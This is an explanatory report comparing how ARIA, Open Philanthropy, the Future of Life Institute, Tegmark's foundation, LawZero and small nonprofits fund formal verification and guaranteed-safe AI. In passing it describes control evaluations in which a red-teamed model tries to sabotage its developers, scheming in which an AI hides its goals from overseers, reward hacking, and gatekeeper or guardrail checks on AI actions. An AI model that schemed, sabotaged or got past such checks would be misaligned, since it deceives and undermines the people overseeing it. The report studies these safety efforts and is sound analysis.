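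Such a large saving is plausible because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty ReLU neurons have at most about a million combinations of "on" and "off", while 200 have at most about 10⁶⁰. The saving does not require worse predictions. On a six-joint industrial robot, the combined small networks were the most accurate of the models that Xiang compared.

The other method concerns compression. Engineers often shrink a network so that it can run on cheap hardware, by removing connections or storing numbers less precisely. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the compressed one. Xiang therefore calculates the largest possible difference between their outputs over a whole set X of inputs:

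ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ for all x in X.

Suppose a network controls the room in the earlier example, and a proof shows that the next temperature is at most 29.5 degrees whenever the current one is at most 30. If the compressed network's control signal never differs from the original's by more than ρ = 0.2, the next temperature is at most 29.7. The room stays below the limit, and nobody has to verify the compressed network from scratch. If ρ were 0.6, the bound would rise to 30.1 and the proof would no longer work.

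Xiang tested eight common compression methods on two image classifiers and used retraining to bring compressed networks closer to the originals. These networks are far smaller than a modern language model and do not control anything. The plan for the following year included integrating both methods into Tran's framework for verifying complete physical systems.

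## Why Open Philanthropy ranked other safety research higher

On 6 February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research, as much as its technical safety team had given in 2024. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) covers 21 research areas but not formal verification, although ARIA had announced Safeguarded AI a year earlier. Open Philanthropy did not explain the omission, but it gave several reasons for its other choices.

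### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas. It put a dagger on areas where it would set a high bar, and advised applicants who had a choice to avoid them.

| Group of areas | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
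| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Most of the starred areas involve provoking language models into misbehaving and studying the results. In a "control evaluation", for example, a red team builds a model that tries to sabotage its developers, and a blue team tries to get useful work out of it safely. Dalrymple's gatekeeper also assumes that the model may be hostile, but it relies on a proof rather than on a determined attacker having failed. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy staff expressed a special interest in settings where the blue team can't win with standard security measures alone. They would probably have been less interested in a formally verified sandbox of the kind ARIA later proposed.

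Open Philanthropy shared much of Dalrymple's diagnosis. It expected many current safety techniques to break down once AI systems could outsmart people, and wanted a more principled theory of how models will behave in new situations. It argued that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, not trial and error. ARIA had made a similar comparison with nuclear power and passenger aviation. Open Philanthropy used its comparison to introduce a group of research areas called "trust from first principles", but it did not ask for proofs of safety in either of the group's two areas.

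### The nearest areas

One of those two areas is "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", which has a star. White-box methods use the numbers inside a network, called activations, as well as its inputs and outputs. This research aims to estimate the probability of a particular bad output that is too rare to turn up in random tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever an internal score rises above 6. In 10,000 random tests, the score follows a standard bell curve and never gets close to 6. Extending this curve beyond the observed scores, a method called activation extrapolation, gives about a one-in-a-billion chance of a score above 6. But if one input in a million contains a phrase that pushes the score up to 8, the true chance of misbehaviour is about a thousand times the estimate. The 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including such an input.

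The set-up resembles guaranteed-safe AI, with a formal description of the inputs in place of a full world model and the forbidden output in place of a safety specification. But it produces an estimate, which can be far too low. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that extrapolation had so far done worse than importance sampling, which tries inputs more likely to cause the bad output and then corrects for that selection. It still preferred extrapolation, which might work for behaviour too rare for any sampling method to find. It also suggested trying new methods first on cases where brute-force sampling could check the answer.

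The other area in the group is the theory of inductive biases. Many different functions fit the same training data, and an inductive bias is a training method's tendency to learn some of them rather than others. Open Philanthropy hoped the theory could show how likely training is to produce "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real goals from the people overseeing it. Learning theory already provides worst-case guarantees, but they are usually too weak to help with large networks. In one classic form, the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many patterns the network could fit. If d is 100 million and n is one million, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

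Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to close this gap between theory and practice. It excluded theory that relied heavily on unrealistic assumptions and required applicants to check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims.

Open Philanthropy did include proofs in an unstarred area on toy models, which are small networks that researchers study to learn about large ones. It cited work by Jason Gross and colleagues that proved facts about such networks, and invited projects that test how proof length depends on how well researchers understand the network.

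Proving that a network correctly reports the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, by checking every possible input takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, cases. If researchers discover that the network works by comparing the numbers in pairs, a proof might need only 64², or about 4,000, comparisons plus some general reasoning. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so a proof about its behaviour would require a great deal of understanding. In this research, a short proof is mainly evidence that somebody has understood the network, and it doesn't show whether the property is worth proving for safety.

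The research area closest to Tegmark's hope of turning trained networks into readable code was more transparent architectures, which Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger. It warned there that rewriting part of a model in natural language or as a logical circuit is not much progress by itself, since one can also describe matrix multiplication in words.

### Reasons for the ranking

Open Philanthropy described its list of 21 areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It did not present them as the most important areas, and it expected to fund some projects outside them, though with lower priority. That formal verification is not on the list is therefore weak evidence that anyone had assessed it and judged it unpromising.

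Staff also preferred experiments on current language models to mathematics "wherever possible". This makes sense for many questions, because experiments can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to write into a specification. Open Philanthropy made an exception for questions that require an exhaustive search of a model's inputs or outputs. It also said theory may become more necessary as AI advances, partly because people may have reason to distrust what AI systems tell them. Tegmark and Omohundro use both points to argue for proofs, so the two sides disagreed more about what was practical in 2025 than about principle.

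Every project had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Research on language models that write verified code could meet this condition. ARIA's first priority, a mathematical language for describing power grids and other physical systems, would have been less likely to meet it.

For all three areas marked with a dagger, Open Philanthropy warned that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It also thought transparent architectures and research into the nature of agency had attracted more intellectual interest than their tractability justified.

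Open Philanthropy expressed these preferences outside that call too. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) lists the technical research it considered valuable, including human oversight of advanced AI, interpretability, resistance to jailbreaks and information security. The list also omits formal verification.

### The gatekeeper as a moonshot

A proposal for guaranteed-safe AI would have fitted best under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", an area marked with a dagger and meant for entirely new research agendas. Dalrymple's gatekeeper is a good case for testing the criteria.

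Open Philanthropy required the core of a moonshot to be technical. The gatekeeper meets this requirement, although ARIA's research on who should set limits on risk might have belonged in Open Philanthropy's separate call on AI governance.

The team had to include people with whatever specialist knowledge the project required. For a power grid, that means formal methods, machine learning and power engineering, which is demanding but feasible.

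Applicants needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field with limited feedback. Researchers in formal verification have made progress on very hard problems, but they get immediate feedback because a proof assistant rejects invalid steps. Judging whether a world model leaves something out is a different skill, and the feedback may not come until there is an accident.

**Relevant targets.** Open Philanthropy wanted to know how an agenda would reduce scheming, or avoid the problem entirely, if all its research succeeded. The gatekeeper does very well on this criterion, because a correct checker would reject a false proof even from a scheming AI.

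To meet the tractability criterion, applicants had to make a strong case that they could solve the agenda's central problems, with some opportunity for real-world feedback. The gatekeeper is weakest on this criterion. In early 2025 nobody had shown that people could write an adequate world model and specification for a complicated physical system, and ARIA's pilots had only just begun. A proposal limited to software would have had a much stronger case but would have been less ambitious.

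**Efficiency.** If a proposal would substantially change how developers train AI, Open Philanthropy preferred that the new method have some chance of matching current language models with the same computing power. It did not require this, and Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper would use existing models. But Dalrymple assumed that safeguarded AI would earn far less than unrestricted AI, so developers would bear a cost later.

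On this reading, the gatekeeper was eligible but would probably have struggled to meet a high standard for tractability. It was also too big, since Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of between $50,000 and $5 million, and ARIA's planned machine-learning award of £18 million was more than four times that maximum. A more realistic start would have been a "planning grant", which Open Philanthropy offered for moonshots and which paid for three or six months of work on a full proposal. The grant to Atlas Computing had a similar purpose, though Open Philanthropy did not describe it as a moonshot.

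### Doubt that it would work

Scepticism about provably safe AI is the most obvious explanation for the gap between ARIA's spending and Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy wrote that moonshots as a class had "failed to make clear progress". In the 2023 call for proposals on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF and its partners, including Open Philanthropy, had already doubted that researchers could verify safety for all possible inputs.

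Its staff were more hopeful about verified software. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the call, recalls that about a year earlier Gross had asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after further conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, gave them $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, which led to the start-up Theorem. With the five grants in the earlier table, this grant brings Open Philanthropy's identified grants for formal guarantees to about $8.2 million.

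Mendel was "reasonably excited" about the field because it could strengthen defences against attack and reduce reward hacking. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) presented Theorem as an example of successful philanthropy. Berger and Oehlsen's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025) also cited Theorem's use of AI to scale up formal verification as an example of better AI making new safety techniques possible.

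Scepticism can explain why Open Philanthropy did not pay for guarantees about physical systems, but not why it left verified software off its list. Even for physical systems the evidence is indirect, because none of these texts assesses guaranteed-safe AI by name. The explanation would be much stronger if an internal review had rejected the approach on its merits, while a grant for a world model of a power grid or a hospital would count against it.

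### Few fundable teams

Open Philanthropy might have spent more if it had found more good applicants. Some months before the call, Favaloro, who was setting up its new technical safety team, wrote that staff had looked into what they were missing and found surprisingly "few excellent, shovel-ready" grants. He was describing technical safety as a whole, so his remark doesn't show that such grants were unusually scarce in formal methods.

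There seem to have been teams to fund. ARIA funded more theory projects than it had planned, and NSF found 11 projects for its first round. Many of these researchers might not have met Open Philanthropy's standards or its condition about language models, but a funder entering the field in 2025 would have had dozens of people to approach.

The pool did overlap. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a list of its seed grants, includes a project by Gross with Theorem and Redwood Research, another organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded. But Theorem's history also shows how much the supply of teams can depend on the funder. Gross first asked for 1% of what he eventually received, and according to Mendel, the founders consider it very unlikely that they would have aimed so high without the grant. Open Philanthropy did not advertise for formal verification proposals in its largest call. If it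 had, and had received few good ones, that would be strong evidence of a shortage.

### ARIA's money

Open Philanthropy may also have thought that the field had enough funding from ARIA, which would fit its general principles. Berger and Oehlsen argue that a risk is a good fit for philanthropy partly because other actors neglect it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement with the technical safety team, includes assessing possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability among the tasks. By February 2025 ARIA had a budget of £59 million for guaranteed-safe AI, well over the $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend on all 21 areas.

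No public statement connects the two decisions. ARIA does not appear in Mendel's post, Favaloro's comment or the essays by Berger and Oehlsen. The original version of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) referred applicants to other funders, including three programmes at the UK's AI Security Institute. It did not mention ARIA, which launched its platform call in the same month. The omission may mean little, since Open Philanthropy invited funders to ask to be listed. But staff relying on ARIA to fund formal guarantees would have had a good reason to send applicants there.

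ARIA's money cannot explain why Open Philanthropy made so few grants for formal guarantees before 2024. Open Philanthropy had funded AI safety since 2015, and ARIA did not publish its plan until 2024.

Open Philanthropy also did not avoid areas where other funders were active. It starred white-box estimation and, in the same entry, referred interested applicants to a Schmidt Sciences call. It asked for work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which is also the subject of an ARIA seed project. Open Philanthropy and ARIA both funded Gross.

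ARIA wanted other funders as partners. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) suggested coordinated funding as a form of international cooperation, and ARIA required applicants for the machine-learning award to bring in other funders. ARIA has also joined Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. A philanthropist who favoured the gatekeeper approach could have added to ARIA's funding instead of duplicating it.

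ARIA's budget may have reduced the pressure on Coefficient to do more after 2024, but there is no evidence on record that it did. An internal assessment that rated the field less neglected because of ARIA would be such evidence. Coefficient made its $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026, after ARIA had cancelled its machine-learning award. One would expect that timing if ARIA's funding had discouraged Coefficient from giving, but rapid progress in AI could also explain it.

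### Too few grantmakers with the right knowledge

The most directly supported explanation is that Open Philanthropy had too few people who could find and judge this kind of work. Mendel wrote that when Coefficient is not funding something, there is "a good chance" that staff lack the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. This matches the warnings on the areas marked with a dagger.

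The team had only three grant investigators in November 2025 and expected to give over $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. Dalrymple had about £15 million a year for a single agenda he had designed himself. Jake Mendel joined the team in November 2024 from interpretability research at Apollo Research, with a master's degree in mathematics, according to his Open Philanthropy staff profile. Another grantmaker commented under his post that without him the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory, because he had helped to attract better proposals, could evaluate them faster and was more comfortable defending them to colleagues. An outside critic who had spoken to Coefficient three times similarly thought it could fund more ambitious alignment research but mostly lacked grantmakers with the necessary technical understanding.

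Mendel had a reason to emphasise the shortage, since he was advertising for new colleagues. But Favaloro had also described hiring as a bottleneck before the call, and the problem continued. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, a member of Coefficient's staff wrote that one fewer hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient had closed a call for proposals to free staff to create new organisations.

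A lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the ranking. Mendel knew enough about formal verification to see the potential in Gross's work, yet he and his co-authors left formal verification off the list. Open Philanthropy also didn't need specialists on its own staff. It had already relied on NSF's reviewers, and it gave the University of Texas at Austin $1.65 million for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity. It could have hired outside reviewers for formal methods too, if it had considered the field promising enough to justify the effort.

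Scepticism and lack of expertise probably reinforced each other. A grantmaker with tens of millions of dollars to give away in a year can fund a control evaluation with a clear experimental result, or spend weeks learning enough category theory to judge a proposal that may not work. Choosing the control evaluation is reasonable even for someone who thinks the theory might be valuable. If Coefficient hired formal methods specialists and they also turned down proposals for guarantees on physical systems, doubt about the approach would look much more important than lack of expertise.

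## The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark and allied donors

Open Philanthropy had few staff who could judge formal methods, whereas the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, had co-written one of the most ambitious arguments for provable safety. Even so, few of the institute's identified grants paid for proofs. Tegmark pursued that work through a separate, much smaller foundation. The largest sums from the institute and allied donors went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which hopes to offer probabilistic guarantees without formal proofs.

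### The institute's grants

In 2015 the institute ran one of the first grant rounds for AI safety, as part of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups shared $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of that amount.

The institute has supported at least two projects on formal verification. It posted descriptions of both in February 2023, a year before ARIA published its plan. In one, researchers would write AI programs together with proofs of their correctness (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The programs would answer questions about probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. For example, a model might connect storms, broken power lines and blackouts, and a program would calculate the chance of a blackout given a storm.

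The researchers planned to verify four such algorithms, each with its own definition of "correct". The junction tree algorithm calculates the exact probability, so a proof can show that its answer is right. Gibbs sampling draws random cases from the model and counts them, so a proof can show only that its answer approaches the right one as the number of cases grows. If the true chance of a blackout is 2% and the program draws 100 independent cases, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none contains a blackout. The program would then report a risk of zero, which is consistent with the proof.

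The other project was closer to ARIA's original aims. The Future of Life Institute backed the developer of KeYmaera, a tool for verifying systems that combine software with physical motion. Researchers had already used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. That analysis took a lot of effort, which is easier to justify for a system that airlines will use worldwide than for a single factory robot. The grant was meant to reduce the effort so that more developers could do this kind of analysis.

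The institute also paid for research on "FlexHEGs", or flexible hardware-enabled governors, which are devices that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to several donors, lists five grants from the institute in a 2024 FlexHEG round. The grants totaled $1 million, of which $493,000 went to the University of Southern California. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs hardware that won't run code without a proof. A chip governor might one day enforce that rule, but it could also enforce rules unrelated to proofs, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

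Several of the institute's other recent programmes had different aims. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 grants, worth $240,000 in total, for research on using AI against problems such as poverty and disease. It has also run programmes on US–China AI governance and on preventing AI from concentrating power. Its July 2026 grant of $1.95 million went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The grant is for general support, not specifically for verification, and the association also works on policy and community building.

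### Tegmark's foundation

Tegmark founded the Beneficial AI Foundation with Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. The foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that AI does not cause harm, and its best-known work is on open-source tools for software verification.

The foundation began very small. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, recorded no full-time employees in 2024. Grantable, which compiles US tax filings, puts the foundation's income at $1,865,000 in 2023 and $125,000 in 2024. The foundation spent about $671,000 in 2024 and ended the year with $721,000, enough for roughly 13 more months at the same rate of spending. Tegmark, its president and treasurer, worked two hours a week without pay.

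The foundation must have found more money or more volunteers since then, because Tegmark said in November 2025 that it was hiring, and five colleagues joined him in presenting its work in Paris in April 2026. Its main project began after the 2024 accounts closed, so those accounts don't show what the project costs.

### From neural network to checked code

Tegmark does not want companies to deploy their most powerful neural networks. In *Provably Safe AI*, his 2025 talk, he proposed using the networks to discover algorithms and then deploying only ordinary software. As in his plan with Omohundro, AI would supply the code and a proof for a small checker to confirm. In Tegmark's example, if Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

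The foundation's main project, Signal Shot, tests only part of this method. Signal is a messaging app known for its strong encryption, which secures the messages of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*. On 20 April 2026 the foundation announced a public effort to verify both Signal's protocol (the rules by which phones exchange keys and messages) and the code that implements it. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes the project as a joint effort with Signal and the foundation. According to *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* by Runtime Verification, a company that hopes to take part, the foundation's programme is funding the proof.

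Signal's engineers have already written the code, in the programming language Rust, so AI does not have to invent an algorithm. People also still write the specifications. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, a presentation on the day of the launch, Tegmark and his colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the job of writing proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are valid, and people check that they are readable, fast and easy to maintain. The foundation wants to automate much more of this process.

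A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean so that people can prove things about it there. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar process for cryptographic code, used in an Ethereum Foundation project. Two commercial AI systems wrote proofs, and Lean's kernel checked every one. But the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful. If Aeneas changed the meaning of a line, a theorem proved about the Lean version might not be true of the code on people's phones.

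The Beneficial AI Foundation has some protection against this for one important library, curve25519-dalek, which Signal uses for cryptographic arithmetic. Besides the Lean version, the foundation maintains one in Verus, where the specifications and proofs are written alongside the Rust code. An error in Aeneas would not affect those proofs.

### A theorem about arithmetic

Tegmark and his colleagues used a function from this library to show what a specification looks like. The library calculates with remainders after division by p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The remainders are too long for a processor to handle in one piece, so the code splits each into five parts, stored as 64-bit numbers. A calculation may leave the parts too large, so the function shrinks them without changing the remainder.

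The same trick works with small numbers. Let p be 97, and store numbers as tens and ones. Since 100 is 97 + 3, the program can replace every 100 with 3 without changing the remainder. Suppose a calculation gives 25 tens and 14 ones, or 264. The program keeps the last digit of each part, leaving 5 tens and 4 ones. It carries the other 10 ones as 1 ten. The other 20 tens make two hundreds, which it replaces with 2 × 3 = 6 ones. The result is 6 tens and 10 ones, or 70, which is the remainder when 264 is divided by 97.

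The result still has 10 ones, although standard notation allows at most 9. Fast code often allows this, as long as the parts stay small enough for the next calculation. The theorem about the actual function therefore states that, for any five 64-bit numbers, each of the five parts is below a stated limit, the number as a whole is below a stated limit, and the remainder has not changed. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ such inputs, so testing could run for the lifetime of the universe and still miss a rare mistake in carrying.

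But correct arithmetic does not make a messaging app secure. The protocol could still contain a flaw that lets an eavesdropper read messages, even if every function works exactly as its author intended. The foundation therefore divides the work into stages:

- The first stage has two halves. One proves security properties of the protocols against a mathematical model of an attacker, including PQXDH, which sets up the first shared key between two people. The other proves that individual Rust functions meet their specifications.
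- The second stage connects the two halves, by showing that the functions really carry out the protocols.
- The third covers the management of sessions between users, and what happens when several protocols run together.

The second stage matters most for Tegmark's larger argument. Until the foundation completes it, the proofs will separately cover a protocol on paper and pieces of code, and an attacker could exploit any mismatch between the protocol and the code.

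### Progress on Signal

At the launch, the foundation had a complete Lean proof for the arithmetic function and a public "trust page" for the Verus version of the library. Much of the first stage was unfinished, and Tegmark and his colleagues asked volunteers to supply missing specifications and proofs, including for simple functions that handle addresses. They did not say how many functions were finished.

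*Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026), an account of the launch by one of the workshop's hosts, also presents Signal Shot as a challenge to the research community. Tegmark had said the previous November that Signal would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app", which remains a goal. Even if the team finishes all three stages, its proofs will cover Signal's protocols and the code that implements them, but not the phone's operating system or user mistakes such as sending a message to the wrong person.

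The foundation is unusually open about such gaps. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is convenient during development but leaves the theorem unproved. The foundation's VeriLib tools collect every "sorry" and every unproved assumption in a project, along with the reason for each, and display them on a map of which functions call which. This helps anyone deciding whether to trust verified software, because developers can truthfully advertise hundreds of proofs even when the most important one depends on a "sorry".

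Signal Shot would be valuable even if Tegmark's other claims were wrong, because AI is making it easier to find flaws in software that hundreds of millions of people use. But it is weak evidence for his plan to replace neural networks with verified code. Signal's software contains no knowledge extracted from a neural network, and cryptographers have precise definitions of what it should do. ARIA's proposed SSH server has the same advantage.

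### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the main donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The table shows the grants on the fund's list that come closest to paying for guarantees.

| Year | Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MIT, Tegmark's group | $223,000 | none | General support |
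| 2024 | Mila | $4,000,000 | none | Safe AI for Humanity |
| 2024 | Topos Institute | $300,000 | none | Developing CatColab, a modelling tool |
| 2026 | Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | $727,000 | General support |
| 2026 | James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 | Research on the foundations of formal verification |
| 2026 | Stanford University | $35,000, plus $40,000 in matching funds | none | Lean Verification for Safe AI |

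Only the last two grants, which total $282,000, have formal verification in their stated purpose. The $2.8 million for Atlas Computing is probably more important because Atlas studies formal specifications, though the money is general support that Atlas may spend as it likes. The sum is nearly 28 times what Open Philanthropy gave Atlas in 2025.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are also behind Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, but his $925,000 for Atlas and Payor did not depend on Open Philanthropy's small team of grantmakers. This supports the view that the shortage of specialists held back some spending, but it does not show that the team would have rejected these projects.

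Tallinn's support for Topos started well before ARIA existed. Between the second half of 2021 and 2026 he gave the institute about $2.4 million, excluding matching funds, mostly for general support. Topos Research UK later won one of ARIA's theory awards for its work on category theory. Tallinn's gifts probably helped keep the relevant mathematicians together until a funder with a specific plan appeared, though they were not grants for AI guarantees.

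Tallinn has also backed people who doubt that such guarantees are possible. In 2022 he gave $170,000 to a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs. His $1 million gift to the Signal Foundation in 2024 was for general support and came two years before Signal Shot, so it did not necessarily pay for the verification that Signal later benefited from.

### The backers of LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, while he was still Scientific Director of ARIA's programme. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, incubated it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors that included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total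 to over $35 million.

The Canadian and German governments then offered far more. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) listed LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had jointly committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the money would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

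The full C$300 million would be more than twice ARIA's £59 million. LawZero could then overtake ARIA as the largest funded effort on guaranteed-safe AI, depending on what counts as a guarantee.

### Scientist AI and probabilistic guarantees

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio questions whether it is wise to keep building AI in the image of human intelligence, including people's biases and capacity for deception. His colleagues at LawZero compare their system to a scientific theory, which describes how the world is, not how it ought to be. They think an AI system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another.

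One use of Scientist AI would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the estimate is too high. This resembles ARIA's gatekeeper, which also puts a check between a powerful model and the world. The underlying question is whether powerful machine-learning systems can satisfy "probabilistic safety guarantees", in the words of an abstract on Mila's website.

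A small example shows how such a guarantee could work. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a water-treatment plant, and the guardrail should block anything with more than a 1% risk of harm. Three theories of the plant are possible:

| Theory | Probability before the data | Probability after the data | Risk of harm if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 10% | 9% | 1% |
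| C | 10% | 1% | 50% |

The average risk, weighted by the probabilities after the data, is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0068,

or about 0.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. If theory C is true, though, the real risk is 50%. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk under any theory that still has a probability of at least 0.5%. Theory C qualifies, so this guardrail would block the action.

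The 0.5% cut-off comes from the same mathematics as the example of the gambler who starts a fair game with £1. If the system updates its probabilities correctly, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty. Each theory here started with at least 10%, and a twentieth of that is 0.5%. So there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always stays above the cut-off and the cautious guardrail never underestimates the risk.

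The theorem is valid, but it assumes that the true theory is on the list, and its guarantee weakens as the list grows. With a million theories that start out equally likely, the cut-off would be 0.000005%, and the guardrail would have to account for many far-fetched theories. Some would predict disaster from almost any action, so the guardrail might block nearly everything.

The biggest difference from formal proof is how the answer is checked. In ARIA's original plan, people would review the world model and a small trusted program would check a certificate for each controller. In Scientist AI, a neural network would learn the theories from data and approximate their probabilities, because there are far too many to calculate exactly, but the theorem assumes exact calculation. If the network gives theory C a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the guardrail will exclude it and allow the action,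 and no proof checker will detect the error.

Scientist AI could be useful where formal proof is infeasible. It could estimate whether a chatbot's medical advice will hurt someone without anyone first writing down a complete model of human psychology. The estimate may be wrong, but critics of guaranteed-safe AI have good reasons to think a formal specification for this task would be wrong too.

On its website, LawZero promises "strong safety guarantees" from fully interpretable and auditable predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, use "strong" more strictly. On their scale of verifiers, an estimate that only approaches the right answer as computation increases falls just short of strong. Scientist AI will probably rank no higher than that unless LawZero can also prove how far its network's estimates may be from the true risk.

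## Small nonprofits between formal methods and AI safety

LawZero is unusually rich for a nonprofit that connects formal methods with AI safety. The others are much smaller and usually combine money from several sources. Many have taken grants from both private donors and ARIA, whose programme ends in December 2027.

### Atlas Computing

Atlas Computing formed in October 2023. Its head, Evan Miyazono, has a doctorate in applied physics and previously worked at the technology company Protocol Labs, where his projects included the Open Agency Architecture, an early version of Dalrymple's plan for ARIA. According to *Announcing Atlas Computing* (2024), Atlas had two staff and had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. It planned to build prototypes and an "ecosystem" around Safeguarded AI, but none of its identified funding comes from ARIA.

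Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, wrote that the fund was sending $800,000 as "speculation grants", which it awards before it finishes evaluating applications. He wanted to hold a 200-person conference and persuade the US standards agency NIST to take provable safety seriously. He had found supporters at Amazon Web Services and several US security agencies, and thought the main obstacle was a shortage of trained people.

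Schmidt Sciences supports Atlas's most relevant technical project. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes it as an AI tool that will generate, review and validate formal specifications for computer code. Even simple specifications can be wrong. Suppose an AI model has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, and so would one that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A good review tool would show people these useless programs before anyone tried to prove that a program meets the specification. Most commercial software, unlike sorting, has no textbook specification to compare with.

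Atlas also contributes to CSLib, an open-source library for Lean. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (*CSLib*, 2026) want the library to do for computer science what Mathlib, Lean's main library, has done for mathematics. Anyone who wants to prove that a program finishes within a certain number of steps first needs a formal definition of a step, and a shared library saves each team from writing its own. Alexandre Rademaker of Atlas is the technical lead, but Atlas shares credit for the work with his co-authors, who include researchers at Amazon, Google DeepMind and Stanford.

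By late 2025 Atlas had changed direction. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) described a plan to help specialists start organisations that would tackle neglected problems with powerful AI. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2026) listed biosecurity and protecting model weights among the possible subjects, and was still raising money for the plan in February. Atlas probably received the $2.8 million in general support from Tallinn and Moskovitz after that, so much of it may go to work unrelated to formal specifications.

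Atlas did get its conference on formal methods and AI, called FMxAI. After the 2025 event, 70% of survey respondents said they would come again and would highly recommend it to colleagues. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the conference led to better research. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* lists another for June 2026.

### Topos Institute

Topos, based in Berkeley, California, develops mathematics and software for combining models of different systems. Its modelling tool CatColab, which Tallinn helped to fund, lets people build formal models together. Ammann cites the tool in ARIA's new thesis, but the known ARIA award to Topos was for theory.

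Many formal models are diagrams. In a simple model of an epidemic, people are susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). One arrow represents infection, which happens at a rate β for each pair of a susceptible and an infected person. Another represents recovery, at a rate γ. Software can turn the diagram into equations:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

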